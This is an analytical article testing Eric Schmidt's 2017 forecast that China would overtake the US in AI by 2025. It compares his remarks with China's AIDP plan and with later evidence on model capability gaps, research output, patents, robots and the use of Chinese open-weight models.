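# Eric Schmidt's 2017 forecast that China would overtake the US in AI by 2025

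## What did Eric Schmidt forecast in November 2017?

On 1 November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told a security conference in Washington that China would catch up with the United States in artificial intelligence (AI) by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. He was summarising a plan that the Chinese government had published that summer, though some news sites reported the 2025 date as his own prediction. When an audience member later asked for his own view, he gave a milder forecast, saying that the American lead would last about five more years and then the two countries might be level. Whether Schmidt was right depends a good deal on which of these statements one tests.

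### The talk

Schmidt chaired the board of Alphabet, which owned DeepMind, the London laboratory that had built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. He also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders who advise the Pentagon on adopting technology developed outside the military. He spoke at the Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Summit, held by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Paul Scharre, who ran its technology programme, interviewed Schmidt and then opened the floor to questions. On 13 November, CNAS published a lightly edited transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (Schmidt, 2017), with a note that he had spoken in a personal capacity and not for the Defense Department.

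The first part of the conversation was about the Pentagon. Schmidt said that the military was not leading in AI, that it should have something like an AI institute, and that its contractors could take five to thirty years to deliver what it ordered. So he had already been pressing the government to move faster when Scharre asked how China and the US compared in talent and innovation.

Schmidt replied that China had announced its AI strategy a month earlier (it was actually in July), that he had read it, and that it was "pretty simple". As he summarized it, China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. According to the transcript, he immediately added that "the [Chinese] government said that".

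He then vouched for the people behind the plan. "Trust me, these Chinese people are good," he said, and gave two reasons. China's leading computer scientists had all come to watch AlphaGo play the country's top Go player in Wuzhen that spring, and Chinese programmers won many of the top places in international coding contests. These are reasons to take the plan seriously, but they don't show that it would succeed by any particular year.

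Scharre asked what the United States should do to avoid being in that position in 2030. Schmidt complained that the country had no national strategy and said that it needed to "get our act together". He compared the moment to 1957, when alarm over the Soviet satellite Sputnik led the United States to start a space programme. He called for more basic research and an immigration policy that would admit people such as Iranian computer scientists. He also said there was "every reason to think we can continue" American leadership, which suggests he thought the country could still avoid losing its lead by 2025.

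Schmidt gave his own estimate in reply to an audience question. The questioner listed China's advantages, including that it had far more state capital and that foreign students were starting to avoid the United States, and asked how likely America was to still be the dominant AI player in five years. Schmidt gave no probability, but he assumed that "our lead will continue over the next five years" and that China would catch up extremely quickly, so that in five years the two would "kind of be at the same level, possibly". He found it "hard to see how China would have passed us in that period", although its rate of improvement impressed him.

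This is not perfectly consistent. A five-year lead can end in a tie only if it shrinks to roughly nothing by around November 2022. That seems the natural reading of his remarks, and it puts parity two years later than the plan summary did. He did not say when China would go ahead.

A few minutes later Geoff Odlum of the State Department, who had asked about limits on exporting AI, told Schmidt, "you said China will be ahead of us by 2020". Odlum had the date wrong, since 2020 was the year for catching up, and he did not mention the Chinese government. Schmidt corrected neither point. He answered that the prospect concerned him but need not mean an arms race. However, he did correct Odlum's next statement, that he had described China as interested in military uses of AI. Schmidt replied that he had said commercial as well as defence purposes, "which is what they've said publicly".

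### The plan's own wording

Schmidt had read the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, or AIDP, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) published an English version, *Full Translation*, by 1 August. The State Council set goals in three steps, which correspond to Schmidt's two statements as follows.

| Date | Goal in the AIDP | Plan summary | Schmidt's own estimate |
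|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and application "in step with globally advanced levels" | China has caught up | US still ahead |
| Late 2022 | None | None | Possibly level; China has not passed |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; "some technologies and applications" at a world-leading level | China is better than the US | None |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications at world-leading levels; China the world's primary AI innovation centre | China dominates the AI industries | None |

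Schmidt's paraphrase is fair enough for 2020 but not for 2025, because he dropped the word "some". The Chinese text, China's State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), also limits the 2025 goal to "part of" (部分) the technologies and applications. Elsewhere in the same document, the State Council described China as already leading the world in speech recognition and visual recognition. If so, China could meet that part of the goal while trailing in most of the field, which Schmidt's "better than us" rules out. The goal also required breakthroughs in basic theory, which were harder to achieve.

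The 2030 goal is closer to what Schmidt said. The State Council wanted China's AI industry to have world-leading competitiveness and to occupy the "commanding heights" of the technology. But several countries can be at a leading level at once without any of them dominating. The phrase about the innovation centre is also less definite than it looks in English. Creemers and colleagues translate one word in it as "primary", while the Foundation for Law and International Affairs's translation, China's State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), has "major". The Chinese word, 主要, allows either, and Chinese has no article to show whether the phrase means the main centre or one of the main centres.

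Schmidt also added the word "us". The State Council compared China with "developed countries" and did not name the United States. It was also franker about China's weaknesses than his summary suggests, acknowledging that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

All of these were goals, which governments set partly to motivate people. The translators disagreed somewhat about how much weight to give them. In the companion analysis *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers likened the plan to a "Santa's list" of wishes, with little on how to fulfil them beyond spending money. He also warned against dismissing it, because it had real political capital and budgets behind it. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster expected Chinese firms to be among the world leaders in several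 applications by 2030, with or without a government plan. Elsa Kania went furthest, as she thought China might surpass the United States. A well-informed reader in 2017 could therefore take the ambition seriously without treating the target dates as forecasts.

### How the plan's date became Schmidt's

Schmidt gave a date at a time when people were ready to hear one. Transformer's 2026 account, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, traces American fear of losing an AI race to the release of the AIDP. Schmidt spoke to a room full of national security officials three months after that release.

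Defense One headlined its report *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt*. The article, by Patrick Tucker (2017), was more careful. It quoted the five-year estimate first and then introduced the three dates as the timeline of China's plan, so readers of the full article could have worked out who had said what. CNAS, which had hosted the talk, reposted the opening of the article with the same headline. Military.com also put 2025 at the top of its report, *Google Exec*, but its opening sentence made the forecast conditional, saying China would surpass the United States in seven years if America did not change its mindset.

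Other outlets reported the same hour of talk differently. The Verge's *Eric Schmidt says America needs to ‘get its act together’ in AI* (2017) led with the five-year estimate and left out the 2020 and 2025 dates. Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence ‘Sputnik Moment’ Is Now* (2017) also gave the five-year estimate, but said Schmidt expected China to "pass us" quickly after catching up. In the transcript, he speaks only of catching up. The Defense Department's own reporter, Garamone (2017), put no date in the headline of *America in Danger of Losing Lead in AI, Innovation Board Chair Says*. The Military Times reporter came closest to reporting both the plan and Schmidt's own prediction correctly. He printed the three dates, noted that Schmidt was "describing the plan", and reported parity within five years as Schmidt's prediction. But he added that Schmidt thought Beijing was on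 track, which is not in the transcript.

Gregory Allen, a fellow at CNAS and one of the two people who had prepared that transcript, also left out the word "some" when he described the plan. He wrote in a December 2017 commentary, *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, that China had announced it would lead the world in AI technology by 2025. Allen added that Schmidt found China's ambitions "completely believable".

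The best argument for holding Schmidt to the date is how he used the timetable. He cast no doubt on it, put it in stronger words than the original, told the audience to believe in the people carrying it out, let Odlum attribute it to him, and based his case for a national strategy on it. Since he used the schedule to frighten his listeners into action, it is reasonable for them to remember it as his. He moved closer to it in January 2020, when he told a congressional committee that a projection of China overtaking the US in five to ten years seemed about right to him.

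The stronger evidence suggests that in November 2017 Schmidt was relaying, and exaggerating, a schedule he found credible, and that his own expectation was later and much less certain. He named the Chinese government as the source immediately after giving the schedule. When asked directly how things would stand in five years, he said the American lead would continue until 2022 and thought China was unlikely to have passed the US by then. He would not have given that answer if he had expected China to be level in 2020.

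### What there is to score

Neither Schmidt nor his questioners defined what it would mean to be ahead in AI. He named Alphabet, Facebook and China's Baidu as the three companies leading the field. He described the AI of the day as systems "very good at imprecise pattern matching", so he was not thinking of the general-purpose chatbots and agents that most comparisons between the US and China are now based on.

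A country can be ahead in AI because it has better models. The usual comparison is between frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Some are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while developers keep the parameters of others private. A country can also be ahead because its scientists publish more and its firms and public services use AI more widely, or because it has more money, skilled people and compute (the processing capacity, mainly from specialised chips, for training and running models).

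A country can lead in AI technology and trail in its commercial use in the same year. Triolo and Webster wrote in 2017 that a Chinese company might build the best language software in the world for Chinese speakers and be unable to sell it in any other language. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies were mostly "running several different AI races". Schmidt's phrase "better than us" reads most naturally as a claim about the technology, and "dominate the industries" as one about business and use.

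That leaves four claims to check, and they are not equally easy to get wrong:

- The plan summary has China level with the United States by 2020, ahead by 2025 and dominant in the AI industries by 2030. Read generously, each date runs to the end of the year. The 2030 part is not yet due.
- The AIDP's goals have China in step with advanced levels by 2020, world-leading in some technologies by 2025 and the primary innovation centre by 2030. The 2025 goal asks for much less than the plan summary does.
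- Schmidt's own estimate has the two countries possibly level around late 2022. The "possibly" makes parity hard to fault him on, but he committed himself more firmly to the view that China would not have passed by then.
- The conditional warning is that the United States would lose its lead if it did not adopt a national strategy, pay for basic research and admit foreign talent. Military.com and Military Times spelled out the "if" more plainly than Schmidt did. He put no date on it, and a test of it has to establish what the United States went on to do as well as how China fared.

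## Had Chinese AI models caught up with or passed American ones by 2020, 2022 or 2025?

American models were ahead at all three dates, at least among general-purpose language models. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese models were roughly seven months behind. Some people think a lead that short barely counts, and Stanford's yearly survey of AI called the gap "effectively closed", so it matters how each estimate was made.

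### 2020 and late 2022

It is hard to judge whether China had caught up by 2020, because AI then consisted of many separate systems, each good at one kind of task, and nobody had put them on a common scale. China had a decent claim to be level with the US in some areas. Chinese companies had placed at or near the top of the US government's face-recognition tests, and in December 2019 Baidu's ERNIE took first place on GLUE, a standard set of English comprehension tests, ahead of Microsoft and Google.

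China was much further behind in large language models, the technology that later took over the field. In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, which could write passable text on almost any subject. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Near the end of the year, Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released a Chinese counterpart, CPM, with 2.6 billion parameters. GPT-3 was nearly seventy times larger, though size is a crude guide to ability.

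Schmidt himself had thought the two countries might be level in late 2022. That August, Tsinghua researchers released GLM-130B, which in their own tests beat the original GPT-3 on a range of English tasks. Reaching that level had taken them about two years. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 the same month, and on 30 November it released ChatGPT, which ran on a much improved descendant of GPT-3. Baidu presented its rival chatbot in March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out.

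Scores from the following years give a rough idea of how large the gap was. In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, Alibaba's Qwen-14B became the first Chinese model to come within a point of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from the family behind ChatGPT, on the index of the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI dates the first Chinese model to surpass GPT-4 to May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. The index has no scores for Baidu's models, so Chinese models may have caught up a little earlier.

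Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, gives a larger figure. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), he says China was two to three years behind in large models before the Chinese company DeepSeek emerged. Zhang is optimistic about Chinese AI, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how far behind it used to be. On any of these figures, Chinese models appear to have been well short of parity in late 2022.

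### The end of 2025

For 2025 there are proper measurements. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI uses a statistical method to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, choosing the values that best predict the observed results, so a model can get a score without being tested on every benchmark. The scale fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

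Epoch AI measures the capability lag by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding how much earlier an American model had first reached the same score, treating scores within one point of each other as tied. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and stayed between four and 14. Every frontier model in that period was American, if one counts Google DeepMind's models as American although the company is partly British.

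These were the top scores around the turn of the year:

| Model | Developer | Released | ECI | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | 153.99 | 151.50–159.37 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 145.28 | 139.81–153.20 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 145.26 | 141.93–148.42 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 145.05 | 142.80–146.99 |
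| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 144.60 | 140.97–147.18 |

The best American model led the best Chinese one by 8.7 points. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that rate, 8.7 points is about seven and a half months of progress.

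The overlap between the error ranges of Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max is only weak evidence that Alibaba had drawn level. Qwen3-Max's range is unusually wide, probably because few people had tested it, and the ranges of the other three Chinese models end well below Gemini's. By September 2026 Epoch AI had re-estimated the scores with more results. The leading American model at the end of 2025 was now OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, at 155.07 (153.04–157.24), and the leading Chinese model was DeepSeek-V3.2, at 146.47 (144.77–147.68), with a gap of more than five points between their ranges. Qwen3-Max fell to 143.82, but its range (140.52–157.77) was still wide enough to overlap with GPT-5.2 Pro's.

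Comparing the release dates of models with similar scores also gives a check on the lag, without assuming a steady rate of progress. On the revised scores, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 were about level with o3, which OpenAI had released roughly seven months before them, in April 2025.

### Stanford's 2.7%

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the main source for the opposite view, states that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed" and that the two countries' models have traded places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025. The evidence comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

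In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1,400 on Arena and the leading American model, OpenAI's o1, scored 1,405. Stanford HAI writes in the same chapter as these scores that R1 briefly "surpassed" the top American systems, which is inconsistent with R1's lower score. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464, a difference of 39 points, which Stanford HAI gives as 2.7%.

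The percentage means very little, because an Arena score has no natural zero. Only the difference between two ratings matters for predicting how often one model beats the other. If the difference is *d* points, the higher-rated model should win a share of the votes equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). For 39 points, that is 56%, leaving ties aside. If Arena had started its scale 1,000 points lower, the scores would be 503 and 464 and the gap would be 8.4%, but voters would still prefer Claude 56% of the time. If the scale had started 1,000 points higher, the gap would be 1.6%.

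A 56–44 split is still close, and it supports a more modest version of Stanford's claim, that someone who asks both chatbots an ordinary question will often not care which answer they get. But this is partly because many ordinary questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, so they don't show much about which model is more capable.

The top American Arena score rose by 98 points between February 2025 and March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap equals about five months of progress. This is a rough conversion from two dates, but it suggests that Stanford HAI and Epoch AI disagree less about the facts than about how to describe them, since a country can be five to seven months behind in a fast-moving field and still have a chatbot that many people like just as much.

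Stanford HAI acknowledges other problems with Arena. Companies may be able to test several variants of a model and publish only the best, and training on Arena-style conversations improves a model's results there. American companies can do these things too (Meta faced similar accusations over Llama 4), so it is unclear which country the distortion favours.

The February 2025 near-tie deserves some weight because it was the closest China came during this period. But R1 looks less impressive on the ECI, where it scored above o1-preview, then four months old, and below the full o1, then one month old.

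### The US government's tests

In November 2025, about a month before the end of Schmidt's forecast period, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI (2025) found it the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. The gap depended on the task. Compared with GPT-5, which was already three months old, Kimi scored slightly higher on one set of competition mathematics problems (93.1% against 91.8%) and was nearly level on general knowledge. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Kimi scored 40.0% against GPT-5's 73.5%.

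CAISI did a fuller evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about level with GPT-5, which put it around eight months behind the leading American models. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains and weighted the domains equally (CAISI, 2026). Its method resembles the one behind the ECI and comes from the statistics of school exams, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and the difference between the two determines the model's chance of solving the task.

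The individual results, set against OpenAI's newest model at the time, show where the gap came from.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79% | 74% |
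| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (held out) | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 71% | 32% |

In DeepSeek's own published results, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models from two months earlier. So the choice of tests changes the estimated lag by around six months.

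CAISI's version is open to doubt because outsiders can't inspect PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, and because the US government isn't a neutral judge of whether the United States is winning. CAISI would reply that a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen, while the answers to public tests leak into training data, sometimes on purpose. The results on the two software benchmarks fit that explanation, since V4 Pro trails by 7 percentage points on the public one and by 34 on the private one. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly.

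But the privacy of the tests can't fully explain the results. V4 Pro did worst on the hacking exercises, which CAISI took from a university's platform and does not count as held out. And neither model could have a large lead on the mathematics tests, because both answer nearly every question correctly.

Others find a similar lag, which is the better answer to the charge of bias. Epoch AI scores V4 Pro at 149.2, just under GPT-5's 150, which also gives a lag of about eight months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, covers 17 benchmarks and puts the best open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. However, V4 Pro may not have been China's best model that spring. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 both have slightly higher ECI scores, and measuring from Kimi K2.6 shortens the lag to a little over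 six months.

In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. They tested only its hacking ability, so the results don't show how far it lagged behind American models overall. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison reflects what those models can do rather than what the public can get them to do.

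### The lag during 2026

Chinese models have come closer to American ones since the 2025 deadline passed, but they have not overtaken them. If they had, Schmidt's forecast would have been only months off. The best example of their progress is Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July. Of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, K3 beat OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

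In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated K3's lag as 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. On the ECI, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months, because K3's score fell between those of two OpenAI models from February and March. Epoch AI has since raised K3's ECI score somewhat, to 157.33, which is still between those two models' scores.

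Short coding problems and tasks a model carries out as an agent make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability, and points out that Moonshot's list contained no serious mathematics. K3 did badly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, trailing a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

Most other estimates for 2026 compare open-weight models with closed ones. That comparison is a reasonable proxy for China against the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months between January and late May. Its method favors the open models, because it counts one as having caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. Requiring the open model to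 score higher raises the lag to six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag at 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks models can complete.

The lag in hacking ability is probably longer, though testers' estimates differ. UK AISI estimated in mid-2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model, was four to seven months behind. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier models. By October, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was the best open-weight model, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind.

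The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka made the shortest recent estimate from a named method. On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. He used Artificial Analysis scores, so his estimate for Kimi is best compared with scaling01's estimate of a month and a half for K3 in July. It doesn't show that the four-to-six-month gap on the ECI has shrunk.

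In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a straight line to open models' lags on the Artificial Analysis index since mid-2024 and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not believe the result. He repeated the exercise for 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. This is a reason to be cautious about extending trends in a single index, including trends that favour China.

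Chinese estimates of the gap are shorter, but they still have China behind. Zhang Yaqin puts the gap since DeepSeek's breakthrough at two to three months. China Daily also quotes a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had fallen to about 3%, from 15% earlier in 2026. The newspaper doesn't explain what the percentage measures, so the figure is no easier to interpret than Stanford's.

### Models that companies hold back

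All these figures compare models that companies have released or let others test. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the true gap because the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how much this could matter. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, and the company launched the model for a restricted group on 7 April. Epoch AI had no score for it, but scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161, about the same as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. When a Chinese model reaches that level, its lag will be about three and a half months shorter if counted from Fable 5's release than if counted from February. That difference is an upper estimate, because the February version may have been less capable than the later one.

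Chinese companies also use their models before releasing them, so only the difference in delay affects the comparison. scaling01 thinks American companies delay longer, partly because they do more safety testing, which might add a month.

A held-back model can also make the usual measure, the capability lag, misleading. The lag is how long ago the best American models were at the level of China's best models today, so it doesn't change if American companies have something far better that no Chinese model has matched. To allow for this, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027 if their trend continued. That would be eleven months after Mythos Preview's launch, about twice the backward-looking lag in the same analysis.

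## Does China lead in research, robots or the use of AI?

China publishes more AI papers than the United States, receives far more AI patents and installs several times as many industrial robots. Its open-weight models are popular with developers abroad, including Americans. The United States still has slightly more of the most-cited papers and releases more notable models, and Chinese chatbots have a small share of the world's chatbot traffic. China's biggest leads are in volume, so whether it was "better than us" in 2025 depends on how much weight volume is given.

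### Papers, patents, models and robots

Most of the usual comparisons come from Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026. The Next Web (2026) gives the Index's robot figures.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of citations to AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the year's 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
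| Share of citations to AI patents, 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Notable AI models released, 2025 | 30 | 50 |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 295,000 | 34,200 |

The first row covers about 258,000 English-language papers, so it leaves out whatever Chinese researchers publish in Chinese. A bigger problem is that the database has no country for 39% of the papers. That probably doesn't change the order, because even if all of those papers came from the US or China, the US would need 63% of them to match China. On these shares, American papers seem to attract about 50% more citations each than Chinese ones, though the missing country data makes that ratio uncertain.

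Paper counts also miss the research that companies don't publish. The number of industry papers among the 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, yet industry produced over 90% of the notable models in 2025. The counts probably understate American research more than Chinese research, since the best American models are closed.

China's patent lead is enormous, but patent offices apply different standards, and a patent doesn't show that anyone uses the invention. The US is well ahead in citations from later patents, which are a rough sign of influence. The comparison in the table is a bit unfair to China, because it goes back to 2010 and most Chinese patents are recent, so they have had less time to collect citations. Patents also mostly cite others from the same country. Stanford HAI accounts for the age difference by following patents for ten years after publication. By then,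 44% of Chinese AI patents have no citations, compared with 19% of American ones. But American filings often cite Chinese patents, so China's patents aren't just padding.

Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or many citations. A model that barely qualifies counts as much as GPT-5. OpenAI had 19 of the models in 2025, and Alibaba, the leading Chinese developer, had 11. According to The Next Web, China's total doubled from 15 in 2024, but Stanford HAI reports that releases fell in every major region. The figure of 15 is probably an older count, from before Epoch AI added more models for 2024.

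The robot figures are weaker evidence of a Chinese lead in AI than they seem. China accounted for 54% of the world's robot installations in 2024, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.*, but it also has a far larger manufacturing workforce than the US. Traditional industrial robots use little AI, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026) still ranks China as a secondary player in making them, behind Japan and Europe.

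Humanoid robots are better evidence that China leads. *The U.S. Humanoid Robot Industry Is Falling Behind* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, credits Chinese firms with roughly 90% of worldwide shipments in 2025. Unitree sold 5,500 of its G1 robots and AgiBot sold 5,168 of its A2 model, while Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla sold about 150 each. The market is young and these numbers are small. Price also explains part of the lead. ITIF had earlier judged many Chinese robots to be 80% as good as the best foreign ones and much cheaper.

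### The Allen Institute's projection

In 2019 Cady and Etzioni, of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, made a forecast that is much easier to check than Schmidt's. In *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, they ranked each year's AI papers by citations, up to 2018, and worked out how many of the top papers came from each country. In 2018 the US share of the top 10% was 29% and China's was 26.5%. They fitted straight lines to the last five years of data and extended the lines until they crossed, which predicted that China would pass the US in the top 50% of papers in 2019, the top 10% in 2020 and the top 1% in 2025.

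Stanford HAI's list of each year's 100 most-cited papers is the closest available check on the last date. Stanford HAI credits each paper to every country where its authors work.

| Year | United States | China | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 | 31 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 | 24 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 | 5 |

The US still led in the top 100 papers of 2024, but that is a harder test for China than Cady and Etzioni's top 1%, which would include about 2,600 papers that year. In their projection China caught up later in the more selective groups, so it may already have passed the US in the top 1%. A straight line through the four leads in the table reaches zero in 2025. Four points are limited evidence, and the 2024 list can still change as citations come in, but the projection looks about right.

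If so, China passed the US around 2025 in one respect, though not the one most people took Schmidt to mean. Cady and Etzioni noted that the US was firmly ahead in best-paper awards and that citations are a noisy measure of impact. They also planned to check whether authors favour papers from their own country when citing, which would help China as its share of authors grows. The AIDP deserves little credit for the trend, because by Cady and Etzioni's count China had passed the US in the number of AI papers in 2006, eleven years before the plan.

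### Who uses Chinese models?

Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. By September 2025, 63% of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Fine-tuning means training a model further for a particular purpose. The percentage is based on uploads, and many uploaded models may have hardly any users.

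OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, measures use by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. In late 2024, American models had 85–90% of the tokens among the site's top seven models, and Chinese models had almost none. By April 2026 the two countries were about level, according to Huxiu's Chinese digest of a RAND report. The shift is just as strong among American customers. In July 2026, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cited a Bloomberg figure that Chinese models had roughly 60% of US companies' tokens on the site. A year earlier their share was below 10%.

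OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, though. Its customers tend to be technically skilled and careful about cost, and its figures exclude consumer chatbots and companies that connect directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. In a separate RAND analysis of web traffic, Chinese models rose from about 3% to 13% of worldwide use over the same period, which is fast growth but still far from a lead.

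Price explains much of the difference between these figures. Huxiu puts the price at about $1–2 per million tokens for the leading Chinese open-weight models and $1–12 for closed American ones. For many programming tasks, a Chinese model is nearly as good at a quarter or a fifth of the price. That saving matters to a company that processes billions of tokens, but, as Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) point out in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, most chatbot users won't notice it because free versions are widely available.

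It is unclear how long the low prices will last. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's China committee, concluded that leading Chinese developers were running heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised compute. Some of their newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The committee is arguing for countermeasures, so it has a reason to stress American dependence. However, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, also think state support played a substantial part and might not continue.

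The use of Chinese models also doesn't show how widely China uses AI. There is little evidence on which country's firms have adopted AI more widely. CIW reports that firms' use of generative AI grew fastest in China and Europe, but fast growth is easier from a low starting point.

RAND's 2026 study of 1,181 American and Chinese firms, *AI Development in the United States and China*, does not fill the gap. RAND did not question the firms, although Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, introduced the study to English readers as a survey. RAND's researchers started with 26,629 candidates from records of careers, papers and patents. They kept 743 American and 438 Chinese companies that develop AI themselves and excluded firms that only use it. AI search agents then filled in most of the details, which people checked for 25 randomly chosen firms.

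The data show where developers expect their products to be useful. In China 30% of the firms work on manufacturing, 26% on transport and 12% on energy, compared with 15%, 15% and 6% in the US. American firms are more likely to work on healthcare, science and cybersecurity. These figures show more clearly that China specialises in manufacturing, transport and energy than that it leads in them, although many people take them as a sign that China is ahead in putting AI into the physical economy. The American sample is much larger, so the percentages amount to about 131 Chinese and 111 American developers in manufacturing, and 114 and 111 in transport. Chinese companies disclose less, so their true numbers may be higher.

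### The AIDP's 2025 goals

China did better against its own plan, the AIDP, than against Schmidt's version of it. The plan's goal was for some technologies and applications to be world-leading by 2025, and humanoid robots and open-weight models both seem to qualify.

The plan's call for major breakthroughs in basic theory is harder to judge. China's growing share of the most-cited papers counts in its favour. However, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and it is the most common design among both Chinese and American AI developers. RAND found no sign that Chinese companies were focusing on a different design. Chinese laboratories have become very good at making models cheaper to run, which is valuable but isn't quite the theoretical breakthrough the State Council called for.

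The AIDP also set a target of more than 400 billion yuan for the "core" AI industry in 2025. The core industry had reached $97.5 billion, or roughly 700 billion yuan, by June of that year, according to a China Internet Network Information Center estimate that the consultancy APCO (2025) repeats. The center is a government body, so the Chinese government both set the target and produced the estimate.

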